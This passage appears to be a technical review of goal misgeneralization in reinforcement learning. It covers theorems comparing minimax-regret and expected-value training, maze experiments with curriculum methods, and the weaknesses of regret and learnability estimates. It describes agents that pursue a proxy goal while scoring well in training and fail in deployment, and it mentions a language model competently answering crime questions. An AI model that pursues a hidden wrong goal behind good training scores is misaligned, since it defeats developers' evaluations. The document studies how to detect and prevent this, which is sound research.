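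1. Choose the policy's behaviour separately for each level. In every C-distinguishing level, pick proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C of the true return. The definition guarantees that some exists. In every other level, pick any proxy-optimal behaviour.
2. Add up the losses in training. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, where proxy-optimal behaviour is also optimal for the true goal. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.
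3. Add up the losses in deployment. The policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is more than β × C.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.95 and C is 0.9. The corner mouse then loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 in deployment. The exact losses depend on the mazes. If the cheese is always 20 moves away by the shortest path, and the corner mouse never reaches it outside the corner, the figures are:

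| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner | 1% | 95% |
| Best possible average return | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| The corner mouse's average return | 0.971 | 0.049 |
| Its loss | 0.010 | 0.932 |
| Limit from Theorem 1 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.855 |

A developer who looked only at average return in training would see 0.971 and might reasonably take the remaining 0.010 for ordinary imperfection.

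Theorem 1 shows that such a policy exists among those that approximate MEV training allows, but it doesn't give the probability that training will find it. The same tolerance also allows a mouse that always fetches the cheese and one that gets lost whenever the cheese is away from the corner. Which of these policies training produces depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some policies rather than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly say they don't model this bias. The theorem would still hold for an algorithm strongly biased toward learning to pursue the cheese rather than the corner.

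The condition that α is no larger than ε is also sufficient but not necessary. If α is 0.1 and ε is still 0.01, a mouse that misses all the cheese outside the corner loses about 0.098 in training, which is more than ε allows. But a mouse that misses it in a tenth of those mazes loses about 0.0098, which is allowed. In general, a policy's average loss over the distinguishing levels in training can't be more than ε ÷ α. That limit is 0.1 in this case and 0.5 if α is 0.02, and there is no limit once α falls to 0.01. A policy with a low average loss could still fail on every level of one kind. If the mouse always fails when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, and deployment consists of such mazes, it will fail every time.

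*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for training without any distinguishing situations. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies throughout training, where every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly on the first in some situation outside training. If a training process can produce any capable agent that is optimal in training, it can produce one that misgeneralizes. The result doesn't require a tolerance, because even perfect training can't separate the goals. The same is true of Theorem 1 when α is 0.

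### Theorem 2: the same tolerance in every level

Theorem 2 is about policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible. Every such policy is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, whatever the values of α, β and C. The proof has four steps:

1. Because the policy sees the level, a single policy can behave optimally in all of them. It has no regret on any distribution, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
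2. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on the distribution that is worst for it.
3. The deployment distribution is one that the adversary could have chosen. The policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret, so it is also at most ε.
4. Since one policy is optimal in every level, average regret on a distribution equals the shortfall from the best average return. The shortfall in deployment is therefore at most ε.

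The first step is to show that a single policy has no regret on all the distributions, as the theorem requires. The end of the printed proof shows only that for each distribution separately, some policy has no regret. A construction elsewhere in the paper's appendix provides the single policy.

An adversary can also put all its probability on a single level, so an approximate MMER policy has a regret of at most ε in every level. Under MEV, ε limits the average loss, and all of the corner mouse's loss comes from the few mazes where the cheese has moved. Under MMER, the adversary picks one of those mazes, with the cheese 20 moves away, where the corner mouse's regret is 0.981. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.01, so MMER excludes the corner mouse, however rare such mazes were in the original distribution.

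Theorem 2 rules out losses larger than ε but doesn't determine what an agent does within that limit. With a tolerance of 0.01 and the cheese 20 moves away, the mouse can arrive up to 10 moves late. If the corner is near its route, it could use those moves to visit the corner before fetching the cheese. It could also take the shortest path in 99 attempts out of 100 and never reach the cheese in the other.

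The theorem covers only levels within the specified environment. If a designer fixes the cheese in the corner and varies only the walls, a mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret in every maze the adversary can build. The mouse therefore satisfies MMER, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its behavior in a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

The theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the worst distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version for weaker adversaries. If the regret of the adversary's choice is always within η of the maximum, the limit on the loss in deployment becomes ε + η. With η at 0.05, the mouse could lose up to 0.06, which still rules out the corner mouse. But if an adversary finds only mazes with the cheese in the corner, the corner mouse has no regret in the mazes it finds, although the true maximum is close to 1. Then η is close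 to 1 and the limit is useless. In the paper's grid-world experiments, UED methods sometimes failed to reach an MMER policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this weakness to shrink as AI improves, because more capable adversaries should be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. That seems plausible for a fixed set of mazes, but more capable agents will probably also work in larger environments with more places for a rare failure to occur. The theorem doesn't imply that adversaries will improve faster than their task grows.

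The first theorem from Dennis and colleagues already excluded the corner mouse from this maze, but it covers only policies that minimize worst-case regret exactly. Theorem 2 allows for imperfect training and needs no gap between successful and failed returns. However, it requires a policy that sees the level, whereas the earlier theorem assumed only that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The two proofs are similar, and neither uses the proxy goal. The larger addition in 2025 is Theorem 1, which shows that the usual objective allows a skilled agent with the wrong goal, while MMER does not.

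Both of the 2025 theorems measure loss against the best achievable return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical results of this kind don't distinguish suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, the corner mouse does no harm, since a maze without a mouse also yields a return of 0. The agent that followed its misleading partner round the coloured spheres did harm, because it scored far below an agent that stands still.

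Marklund and colleagues call performance below this baseline detrimental. They measure how catastrophic it is by how far it falls towards a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Regret does not capture this distinction. A loss of 0.01 could come from a short delay every time or a 1% chance of complete failure, and a designer might accept the delay but not the risk.

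### The converse

Corollary 3 is the converse of Theorem 2. If a policy is within ε of the best average return on every possible distribution of levels, it is an approximate MMER policy with the same tolerance. This is because its regret is at most ε even on its worst distribution, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. Together, the two results mean that the approximate MMER policies are exactly those that are approximately optimal by the MEV standard on every distribution.

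Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that MMER, or some refinement of it, is the right objective for anyone who wants to be certain of finding every policy that never misgeneralizes. They acknowledge that other training methods could find some of these policies. Domain randomization might do so in the maze if the cheese appeared often enough in every part of the grid. The corollary also concerns robustness to every possible shift, which is more than a designer needs if they expect only certain kinds of maze in deployment.

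The corollary affects how to compare the first two theorems, which use the same symbol for the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 is much harder to achieve under MMER, where it applies to every level, than under MEV, where it applies to one average. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time might get within 0.01 of the best average return but only within 0.3 of the smallest worst-case regret. The theorems compare what the two objectives permit at equal tolerance, so they don't establish which training method gives the better agent for the same effort.

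### When the agent can't see the whole level

The mouse has a complete map, but many agents, such as those trained with PAIRED, see only part of a level at a time. With such a partial view, no policy can take the shortest path in every maze, so the first step in the proof of Theorem 2 fails.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result by considering only policies that behave in the same way in situations that look the same. The average regret of such a policy has two parts. One is its shortfall from the best average return that any policy of this type can achieve. The other is irreducible regret, the amount that would remain even for the best of them. Theorem 3 puts the limit on the shortfall in deployment at ε + g, where

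g = (smallest achievable worst-case regret) − (smallest achievable regret on the deployment levels)

The T-shaped mazes from Beukman and colleagues show how large g can be if the agent fully sees the ordinary mazes in the same environment. The T-shaped mazes have an unavoidable regret of 1, because the agent has to guess which arm holds the target.

If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, the smallest achievable regret is 0, so g is 1. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 1 + ε in mazes where no agent can fall short by more than 0.9. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes and runs to an empty corner in all the others satisfies MMER, because its regret in the ordinary mazes never exceeds 0.9 and the adversary can't increase regret by switching to them. The full guarantee applies if deployment consists of T-mazes with the target equally often in either arm, because the smallest achievable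 regret there is also 1 and g is 0.

So in a partially observable environment, a few levels with unavoidable regret can remove the protection against goal misgeneralization on all other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a limitation of standard MMER and suggest a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' round-by-round procedure. That would work in this example, because the second round would concentrate on the ordinary mazes, where regret can fall to 0, and would rule out the agent that runs to the corner.

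Beukman and colleagues note, however, that their refinement may not reach the lowest worst-case regret possible in the remaining levels. After the first round, the agent must keep its earlier behaviour in any situation that could also have arisen in the levels already used, so the procedure reaches only the lowest worst-case regret compatible with that behaviour. For example, if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze for its first ten steps, the agent has to spend those steps acting as it would in a T-maze, even if this leads away from the cheese.

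### Maximizing the lowest return instead

In worst-case adversarial training, the adversary looks for low return instead of high regret. The corresponding objective, maximin return, might also seem to exclude a corner mouse, because the mouse gets no return when the cheese is elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that maximizing worst-case return (the maximin standard) may not prevent goal misgeneralization. Let v be the best achievable return in the least rewarding level. No policy can guarantee more than v, so any policy that gets at least v in every level is optimal by this standard. In Theorem 4, they construct such a policy that gets only the smallest return that meets this requirement in levels the adversary doesn't use. If some mazes have no path to the cheese, v is 0 and every policy is optimal by the maximin standard, including the corner mouse, the lost mouse and a mouse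 that never moves.

The problem comes from levels where even the best policy gets a low return. If every maze had a path to the cheese, and the shortest path in the worst maze took 60 moves, v would be about 0.943. A maximin policy would have to average at least that much in every maze, which the corner mouse can't do.

The paper also tests maximin return. The researchers replaced the regret estimate in robust PLR and two versions of ACCEL with the negative of the agent's average return, so that the adversary kept the levels where the agent did worst. They trained agents in the maze with the cheese in the corner and in a game of keys and chests. The adversaries quickly filled their buffers with levels where the agent scored 0. For most mixtures of training mazes, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner and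 7% of those with the cheese placed anywhere.

The resulting agents failed to learn the maze at all, and did badly whether or not the cheese was in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the agents hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that maximin training works poorly in an environment with unsolvable levels, but only the theorem supports the claim that such training can produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal.

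Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether other ways of choosing levels, such as learnability, would help. They suggest that any method could help if it leads to more training on distinguishing levels. Learnability would do this for a mouse that sometimes fetches cheese from outside the corner, but not for one that never does, because mazes with cheese outside the corner would then have a learnability of 0 even though their regret is close to 1.

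## The 2025 maze experiments

Theorem 2 applies to agents whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum, but it doesn't show that existing methods can produce such agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether they can in three small worlds. They compared domain randomization with the UED methods robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them.

### Cheese, dishes and chests

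All three worlds have the same grid size, wall density and step limit as the mouse's maze described earlier. The mouse again has a complete map, as Theorem 2 requires.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for the first arrival in the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
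| Cheese on a dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | 1 for reaching the dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish in separate random places |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | Reward for keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The first world is that earlier maze. In the second, the proxy is a dish whose position changes between levels, rather than a fixed place. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that reaches an empty dish first gets no reward. Apart from the reward, the cheese and the dish play the same role. To produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, the researchers gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's.

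The third world follows the experiment Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. Opening a chest uses up a key, so the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. The division into two kinds is approximate, because even the best policy sometimes makes a short detour to pick up several keys at once.

Suppose the best route through a level with ten keys opens the chests on moves 15, 40 and 70, for a return of 2.88. A mouse that collects every key first and opens the chests on moves 100, 110 and 120 gets 2.69. A slower mouse that opens only two chests, on moves 100 and 115, gets 1.80. Collecting spare keys therefore lowers the return mainly when it leaves the mouse too little time to open every chest.

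*jaxgmg*, an open-source library for studying goal misgeneralization, contains worlds with the same three names. It also has three worlds that the 2025 experiments don't cover, including a simplified version of the task in which an agent follows a partner.

### From one level in 100,000 to every level

Each world has two level generators, one for non-distinguishing levels and one for mostly distinguishing levels. The researchers mixed the two so that the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and added shares of 0 and 1 as baselines. Each round of training runs 256 levels in parallel for 128 steps. Under domain randomization, 200 million steps therefore cover about 1.56 million levels, and at the smallest positive share only about 16 would be distinguishing.

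All the agents used the same kind of neural network, an adaptation of IMPALA that Langosco and colleagues had also used. They learned by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Training lasted 200 million steps in the corner and dish mazes and 400 million in the world of keys and chests. The experiments used eight random seeds for the corner maze, three for the dish maze and five for keys and chests.

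They then measured each agent's average return in 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. In the corner maze, some of these levels have no path to the cheese, so even a perfect agent can't average close to 1. The average return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels is a better guide to the highest score to expect.

Every method learned from the same number of steps, but the UED methods also played extra levels just to score them. A UED run in either cheese world took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

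The researchers paired each UED method with two ways of estimating regret:

Best-seen estimate = highest return ever obtained in the level − current average return

Exact-optimum estimate = best possible return in the level − current average return

The best-seen estimate needs no knowledge of the task and represents what UED methods can currently do. The exact-optimum estimate needs a program that solves every level, and the researchers included it to simulate a better estimator than is available in practice.

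In the corner maze, the solver only has to find the shortest path to the cheese. In the dish maze, it treats a separate dish as an obstacle because reaching the dish ends the episode.

The highest possible return takes more work to calculate in keys and chests. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to choose three keys in order, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to combine the two sequences so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest. The solver calculates the return for all 21,600 combinations and takes the highest.

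### How rare is too rare?

Domain randomization produced goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and in keys and chests unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but had not tested smaller shares above zero. The share needed evidently varies a good deal between environments.

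When 1% of the levels in the corner maze were distinguishing, mice trained with domain randomization still went to the corner, while mice trained with any of the four combinations of UED method and estimator went to the cheese. Some of these combinations still produced mice that went to the cheese at lower percentages.

Robust PLR with the best-seen estimate was the least reliable combination overall. ACCEL with the exact optimum was the most reliable and prevented goal misgeneralization in all three worlds at every positive share tested. ACCEL draws about as many new levels as it uses for learning, so at the smallest share its generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels over a whole corner-maze run.

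Abdel Sadek and colleagues also looked for failures that an average might hide. They took one trained mouse from each setting in the corner maze and tested it in 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Mice trained with more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels, generally succeeded in more of the versions.

Some mice had blind spots, particular squares where they did badly. These mice had improved on domain randomization but did not meet the assumption in Theorem 2 that an agent has no blind spots at squares it could easily reach.

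### How a few mazes filled the buffer

The researchers tracked how often each adversary chose distinguishing levels during training. In the two cheese worlds, every adversary chose them at a higher rate than the generator produced them. In keys and chests, this held with the exact optimum but not with the best-seen estimate.

Suppose a mouse in the corner maze has learned to run to the corner. It has almost no regret in mazes with the cheese there, so those mazes lose priority. The generator then produces a maze with the cheese elsewhere, 20 moves away. With the exact optimum, the estimated regret is 0.981 as soon as the mouse fails, and the maze ranks high in the buffer of stored levels. With the best-seen estimate, the maze gets no priority until the mouse has reached the cheese at least once by chance. After that, the estimate stays high as long as the mouse usually fails.

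Robust PLR can replay a distinguishing maze but cannot alter it. ACCEL can also make copies with different walls and starting squares, applying 12 random changes at a time. In the main experiments, these changes never moved the cheese in the corner maze, so they could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one. But ACCEL could make many more distinguishing mazes from a single one, which helps explain why ACCEL with the exact optimum did so well from so few examples.

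However, every adversary chose fewer distinguishing levels as those levels became rarer in the generator's output. The guarantee in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on how rare they are, but the adversaries in these experiments could replay or copy only the distinguishing levels they received from the generator, so they had few to use when such levels were rare.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

A low return in the distinguishing levels could come from a corner mouse or a lost mouse. The researchers therefore made two further measurements.

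The researchers first tested the agents in 256 non-distinguishing levels. In both cheese worlds, the agents got high returns regardless of the training method or the share of distinguishing levels in training, so the agents that failed in distinguishing levels could still find their way through mazes. In keys and chests, the only agents that did not get high returns were those that had trained entirely on distinguishing levels and had never seen a level with few keys and many chests.

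They then scored the agents' behaviour in the distinguishing levels against the proxy goal. Proxy returns were high where true returns were low, and fell as true returns rose. The two measurements together indicate that the agents had kept their skills and were mainly pursuing the proxy.

The dish maze provides especially direct evidence of goal misgeneralization. When the cheese and dish are apart, an episode can end with the mouse reaching either one or neither, but never both. A high proxy return therefore means that the mouse usually went to the dish. In the corner maze, the mouse can visit the corner and still fetch the cheese, so diagnosing goal misgeneralization requires both a high proxy return and a low true return.

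The evidence is weaker in keys and chests, where the researchers found it difficult to define a single proxy goal and instead measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A level with three chests never requires more than three keys, so a mouse that carries more has probably given keys too much priority. But the mouse picks up a key whenever it steps on one, so a mouse wandering aimlessly among ten keys could also end up carrying several. The number of keys therefore distinguishes a mouse that prioritizes keys from one that wanders aimlessly less clearly than a visit to the dish does.

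### When the adversary chose the wrong levels

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used the best-seen estimate. This appears to be because the mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a distinguishing level, where only three chests are available, compared with ten in a non-distinguishing level.

Suppose the slow mouse with a return of 1.80 has never done better in its level, where 2.88 is possible. The best-seen estimate of its regret is 0, although the true value is 1.08. In another level, with ten chests, the mouse usually gets 1.80 but once got 2.70. The estimate there is 0.90, so the adversary prioritizes the second level. The mouse then gets more practice where chests are plentiful and less where its habit of collecting keys does the most harm.

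Robust PLR with the same estimate also failed to increase the share of distinguishing levels in this world, but the error did more harm to ACCEL. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage. Because ACCEL can copy and vary the levels it scores highly, it also produces variants of levels that it scored highly by mistake.

ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization in the same world when it used the exact optimal return instead of an estimate. Only the estimator changed, so this is good evidence that the estimate caused the failure. But this fix isn't available for most tasks, such as driving in traffic, because nobody can calculate the optimal return for them.

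The weakness extended beyond this experiment, since Rutherford and colleagues had found that commonly used estimates of regret did not track actual regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose improving the estimates either by adding a second agent that estimates the best possible return, as in PAIRED, or by making more use of the critic's predictions. Mead and colleagues later took the second approach with maximised negative advantage, their formula based on drops in those predictions.

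Such a formula could help with keys and chests, because it doesn't require the mouse to have achieved a high return in the level. But it would depend on the critic having learned the value of chests. If the critic overvalued spare keys, it might predict no loss when the mouse went past a chest to collect another key. This is plausible because the critic in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

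### Training with no distinguishing levels

When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, robust PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to amplify. The researchers tested whether different editing rules would help. The table shows the rules applied to a corner maze with the cheese elsewhere, when 1% of the generator's mazes are distinguishing. The percentages are derived from the rules, leaving out the small chance that a random position is the corner.

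| Editing rule | Copies that still have the cheese outside the corner |
|---|---|
| Never move the cheese (the main version) | 100% |
| Reset the cheese once per copy, to a random place 1% of the time and to the corner otherwise | 1% |
| Give each of the 12 changes a 1-in-12 chance of being such a reset | About 36% |
| Always move the cheese to a random place | Nearly 100% |

Performance under the first three rules followed the order of these percentages, with never moving the cheese best, occasional resets second, and a reset in every copy worst. This supports the explanation that ACCEL succeeded by preserving and multiplying rare mazes, because all three versions started with the same generator and differed only in what happened to the copies. In keys and chests, where the equivalent edits change how many of each there are, occasional resets did as badly as the main version with the best-seen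 estimate.

Unlike the others, the fourth rule can turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. With this rule, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels under both estimators even when the generator supplied none. This was the only version that could prevent goal misgeneralization in that case.

A designer could use the fourth rule without knowing that the corner was a proxy, but would have to let edits move the cheese. A designer who allows this could also write a generator that places the cheese at random, which would give domain randomization plenty of distinguishing levels too. The experiment shows that an adversary can make up for an unvaried generator if its edits are broad enough. It doesn't show an advantage over domain randomization when both methods can vary the same things.

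### Smaller changes and longer runs

The researchers also trained the mice with distinguishing mazes that differed less from the usual ones. They placed the cheese within a square region around the corner, varied the size of the region, and mixed in these mazes as 0.03% to 1% of training. Then they tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the grid.

Domain randomization did badly for every region size. The UED methods used the unusual mazes more often, and in some cases mice trained with them generalized from small displacements of the cheese to larger ones, learning to reach cheese well outside the region. Theorem 2 doesn't predict this success, because it covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. The evidence is limited, since the researchers used three seeds for one of the four shares and one seed for each of the others.

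Another possible explanation for UED's advantage is that the agents trained by domain randomization needed more time. An experiment in the dish maze tested this by extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped going to the dish. This fits Theorem 1, in which longer training makes it harder for an agent to keep the wrong goal.

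The lower the share, the less the extra training helped. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization did not match the results of most UED methods after 200 million. At the speeds reported for the main experiments, 1.5 billion steps would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for the shorter UED run. UED's extra computing time therefore can't explain its advantage in this world.

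A last set of experiments varied the number of copies of the dish's position that the mouse's network received, from 1 to 24. The main version of the dish maze used six. With one copy, every method was somewhat resistant to goal misgeneralization, including domain randomization at small shares of distinguishing levels. With more copies, domain randomization became much more likely to produce mice that went to the dish, while the UED methods did about as well as before.

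This experiment shows that inductive bias, which Theorem 1 leaves out, can matter a great deal. Repeating one part of the input made the wrong goal more likely, even though the reward and the mazes stayed the same. The 1% threshold for domain randomization in the dish maze therefore depends partly on the decision to use six copies.

The number of copies had almost no effect on how often the adversaries chose distinguishing levels. The researchers suggest that extra copies may change how the mouse responds to those levels without preventing the adversaries from detecting the mouse's high regret there.

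## What return and regret scores do not show

In the dish maze, the adversaries found the levels that separated the cheese from the dish without information about which was the proxy. They did not need a theory of an agent's goal, so regret is useful against unforeseen failures. But two agents can fail for opposite reasons and get the same score.

### Failures that nobody had named

A search through football situations shows how much a score can uncover by itself. TiZero, the football program whose weaknesses Samvelyan's thesis maps, had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier programs by a large margin. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, compared it with 51 reference policies: 48 saved versions of TiZero from earlier in its training and three simple bots that come with the game. A team gets 1 for scoring a goal,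 −1 for conceding one and 0 if neither happens within 128 steps. For each situation,

estimated regret = (reference policy's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

averaged over four repetitions. A positive value means that another policy did better from the same position, so TiZero could have done better too. The search turned up poor attacking play near the opponent's goal, passes to offside players and own goals. In about 90% of the situations it found, according to Samvelyan, a nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero. Nobody had to list these mistakes in advance.

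The method misses any mistake that all the reference policies share. Most of them were earlier versions of TiZero, so a mistake learned early in training could go unnoticed. Someone also has to watch the recordings to interpret the failures. The regret could be the same whether an agent passes to an offside player because it never learned the rule or because it learned to value moving the ball forward above everything else.

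Research on returns also revealed a problem that later mattered for safety. While studying solve rates, Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual regret estimates were unreliable. The same weakness later impaired ACCEL in the game of keys and chests. An experimenter who measured only which goal the mouse pursued would have seen that training failed, but would have had no reason to suspect the regret estimate.

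### More skill for the wrong mouse

In the earlier maze with the moved cheese, the lost mouse and the corner mouse both have a success rate of 0. Even a success rate above 0 doesn't show that a mouse is seeking the cheese, since a corner mouse will run into any cheese on its route. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this in CoinRun by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible.

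*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) describes a planning agent that shows why it matters which mouse a designer has. The agent uses a transition model to predict the outcomes of its actions and a reward model to evaluate them.

Suppose the lost mouse has a correct reward model, which favours the cheese, but a poor transition model. The corner mouse's reward model favours the corner. Suppose also that each mouse plans only once, that a plan fails if any predicted move is wrong, and that errors are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves.

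| Accuracy per move | Lost mouse reaches the cheese (15 moves) | Corner mouse reaches the corner (12 moves) | Corner mouse reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| 99% | 86% | 89% | 0% |

The same improvement makes the lost mouse useful and makes the corner mouse better at reaching the wrong place. The lost mouse's success rate rises sharply while the corner mouse's stays the same, so a designer who looks only at success rates would miss the large change in the corner mouse's behaviour. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann conclude that measures that normally improve generalization may be "ineffective or harmful" if the goal is wrong.

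In this maze the extra skill does no damage, because the corner is empty. But in general, Langosco and colleagues argue, a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. The language model InstructGPT gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that goal misgeneralization may have been the cause, though they call this speculative. A more knowledgeable model with the same fault would give criminals more useful answers.

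The argument is clearest for agents with separate transition and reward models. The mice in the 2025 experiments did not have these separate models, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say it is an open question how far networks of that kind plan towards goals internally.

It is also uncertain whether more capable systems will tend to fail in the corner mouse's way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the errors of AI models into two parts:

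error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent deviation, such as steady pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. This distinction could separate the two mice without anyone naming a proxy. If we measured the square where each mouse ends up, the corner mouse would show no variance, while a lost mouse that ends up somewhere different each time would show a lot. Their returns would not distinguish them, because both mice always get 0. But consistency doesn't prove that a mouse has a goal, since a mouse that always gets stuck in the same dead end is also consistent. In the paper's experiments, more capable models made smaller errors. Their errors became more consistent on easy tasks but less consistent on hard ones, where they looked more like accidents.

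In response to Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's argument, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they expect more capable systems to make better adversaries too. A simpler reply follows from the definition of regret. In the maze with the moved cheese, regret is equally high for both mice, so choosing that maze benefits an adversary equally in either case. Training that brings regret close to 0 in every maze must therefore correct both faults.

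Training that falls short of this can still produce a mouse that is skilled at reaching the corner, as some of the 2025 experiments did. If an adversary can vary only the walls, harder mazes will improve the mouse's navigation without changing its goal, the outcome Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn about.

### Regret and learnability disagree about the corner mouse

Researchers who care about solve rates may have reason to choose different algorithms from those who care about goals. Learnability, which Rutherford and colleagues recommended in place of regret, is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The table compares learnability with true regret for cheese 20 moves away, assuming that the mouse takes the shortest path whenever it succeeds.

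| Success rate | Learnability | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.981 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.491 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The corner mouse is in the top row, where its learnability is the same as for a maze it has mastered.

The algebra shows where the difference comes from. If a success counts as 1, however long it takes, regret is 1 − p, and

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

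The same division into bias and variance applies to success. Learnability measures only the variance, so it is higher on levels where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When an agent fails every time, for whatever reason, there is only bias, so learnability is zero.

The effect on training can be large. Suppose 1% of the generator's mazes have the cheese outside the corner, all of them solvable. The 5,000 levels that Rutherford and colleagues' algorithm draws by default then include 50 such mazes. If the mouse never reaches the cheese in them, and at least 1,000 of the other mazes have a learnability above 0, none of the 50 is among the 1,000 that the algorithm keeps. Mazes with moved cheese can then appear only in the half of the training levels that the algorithm draws at random, so they make up 0.5% of all training levels, half as much as under domain randomization. If the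 algorithm ranked the same 5,000 mazes by true regret, it would keep all 50 as long as the mouse did well in most of the others. They would be 5% of the levels it kept, and mazes with moved cheese would make up 3% of all training levels.

These figures follow from the algorithm's rules, and no experiment has confirmed them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability against goal misgeneralization, and no later paper appears to report a test. The contrast might be smaller in practice for several reasons.

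During training, the mouse explores by choosing its moves partly at random, so it sometimes reaches the cheese by chance. The algorithm plays each candidate level for 2,000 steps, enough for about 15 full attempts at a maze. If the mouse succeeds 1% of the time, it has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, so about 7 of the 50 mazes would score above 0. One success in 15 attempts gives a learnability of 0.062, which would put a maze near the top of the list if the mouse had already mastered nearly everything else. Training on that maze would then raise the mouse's success rate, and with it the maze's score. Learnability might therefore correct a wrong goal late in training, once the scores of ordinary mazes have fallen.

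Regret has its own trouble with levels the agent never solves, because most programs have to estimate it. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which describes a curriculum for language models that solve reasoning problems, uses a simple formula. For a problem that the model attempts n times with s successes,

estimated regret = (1 if s is at least 1, otherwise 0) − s ÷ n

A problem with no successes has an estimated regret of 0 by definition. The paper's reason is that such a problem gives the model nothing to learn from. For a true success rate p, the average value of this estimate is

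1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p

With two attempts, this estimate averages exactly p(1 − p), the formula for learnability. With more attempts it gets closer to true regret, but slowly if success is rare. At a success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 0.07 after 8 attempts and 0.62 after 100, while the true regret is 0.99. At a success rate of 0, the estimate is 0 however many attempts the agent makes. The estimate that Mead and colleagues proposed in 2026 is also 0 for any level the agent has never solved. Both estimates would therefore miss a corner mouse that never finds the cheese. A solver that computes the best possible return avoids the problem, as does a reference policy that goes to the cheese.

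Even with a perfect regret score, the adversary could choose levels that teach the mouse nothing. Monette and colleagues point out that levels with high regret may not be "conducive to learning at all". If every attempt brings a return of 0, the mouse cannot learn from the returns which attempts were better. Training in the 2025 experiments did succeed when the adversary knew the best possible return, so the mice had probably reached some of the moved cheese by chance.

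Monette and colleagues extend learnability to tasks without a simple success or failure by using the variance of returns. In the earlier keys and chests example, a mouse that collects every key first gets a return of 2.69 where 2.88 is possible. If it does so every time, its regret is 0.19 but the variance of its returns is 0. A wrong habit can thus have a learnability score of 0 even when the mouse opens every chest.

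The nearest evidence so far comes from Mead and colleagues' experiment with mazes in which agents occasionally needed a key. Training on learnability did poorly, and PLR with either of the older regret estimates did extremely poorly. PLR with the new estimate did best among the methods that select from random levels. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an episode may provide too little information when a few levels require more complex behaviour. Mazes with moved cheese are also rare levels that require different behaviour, so the result gives some support to the derivation. But the experiment tested whether agents could learn to use a key and had no proxy goal.

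### Disappointing or catastrophic

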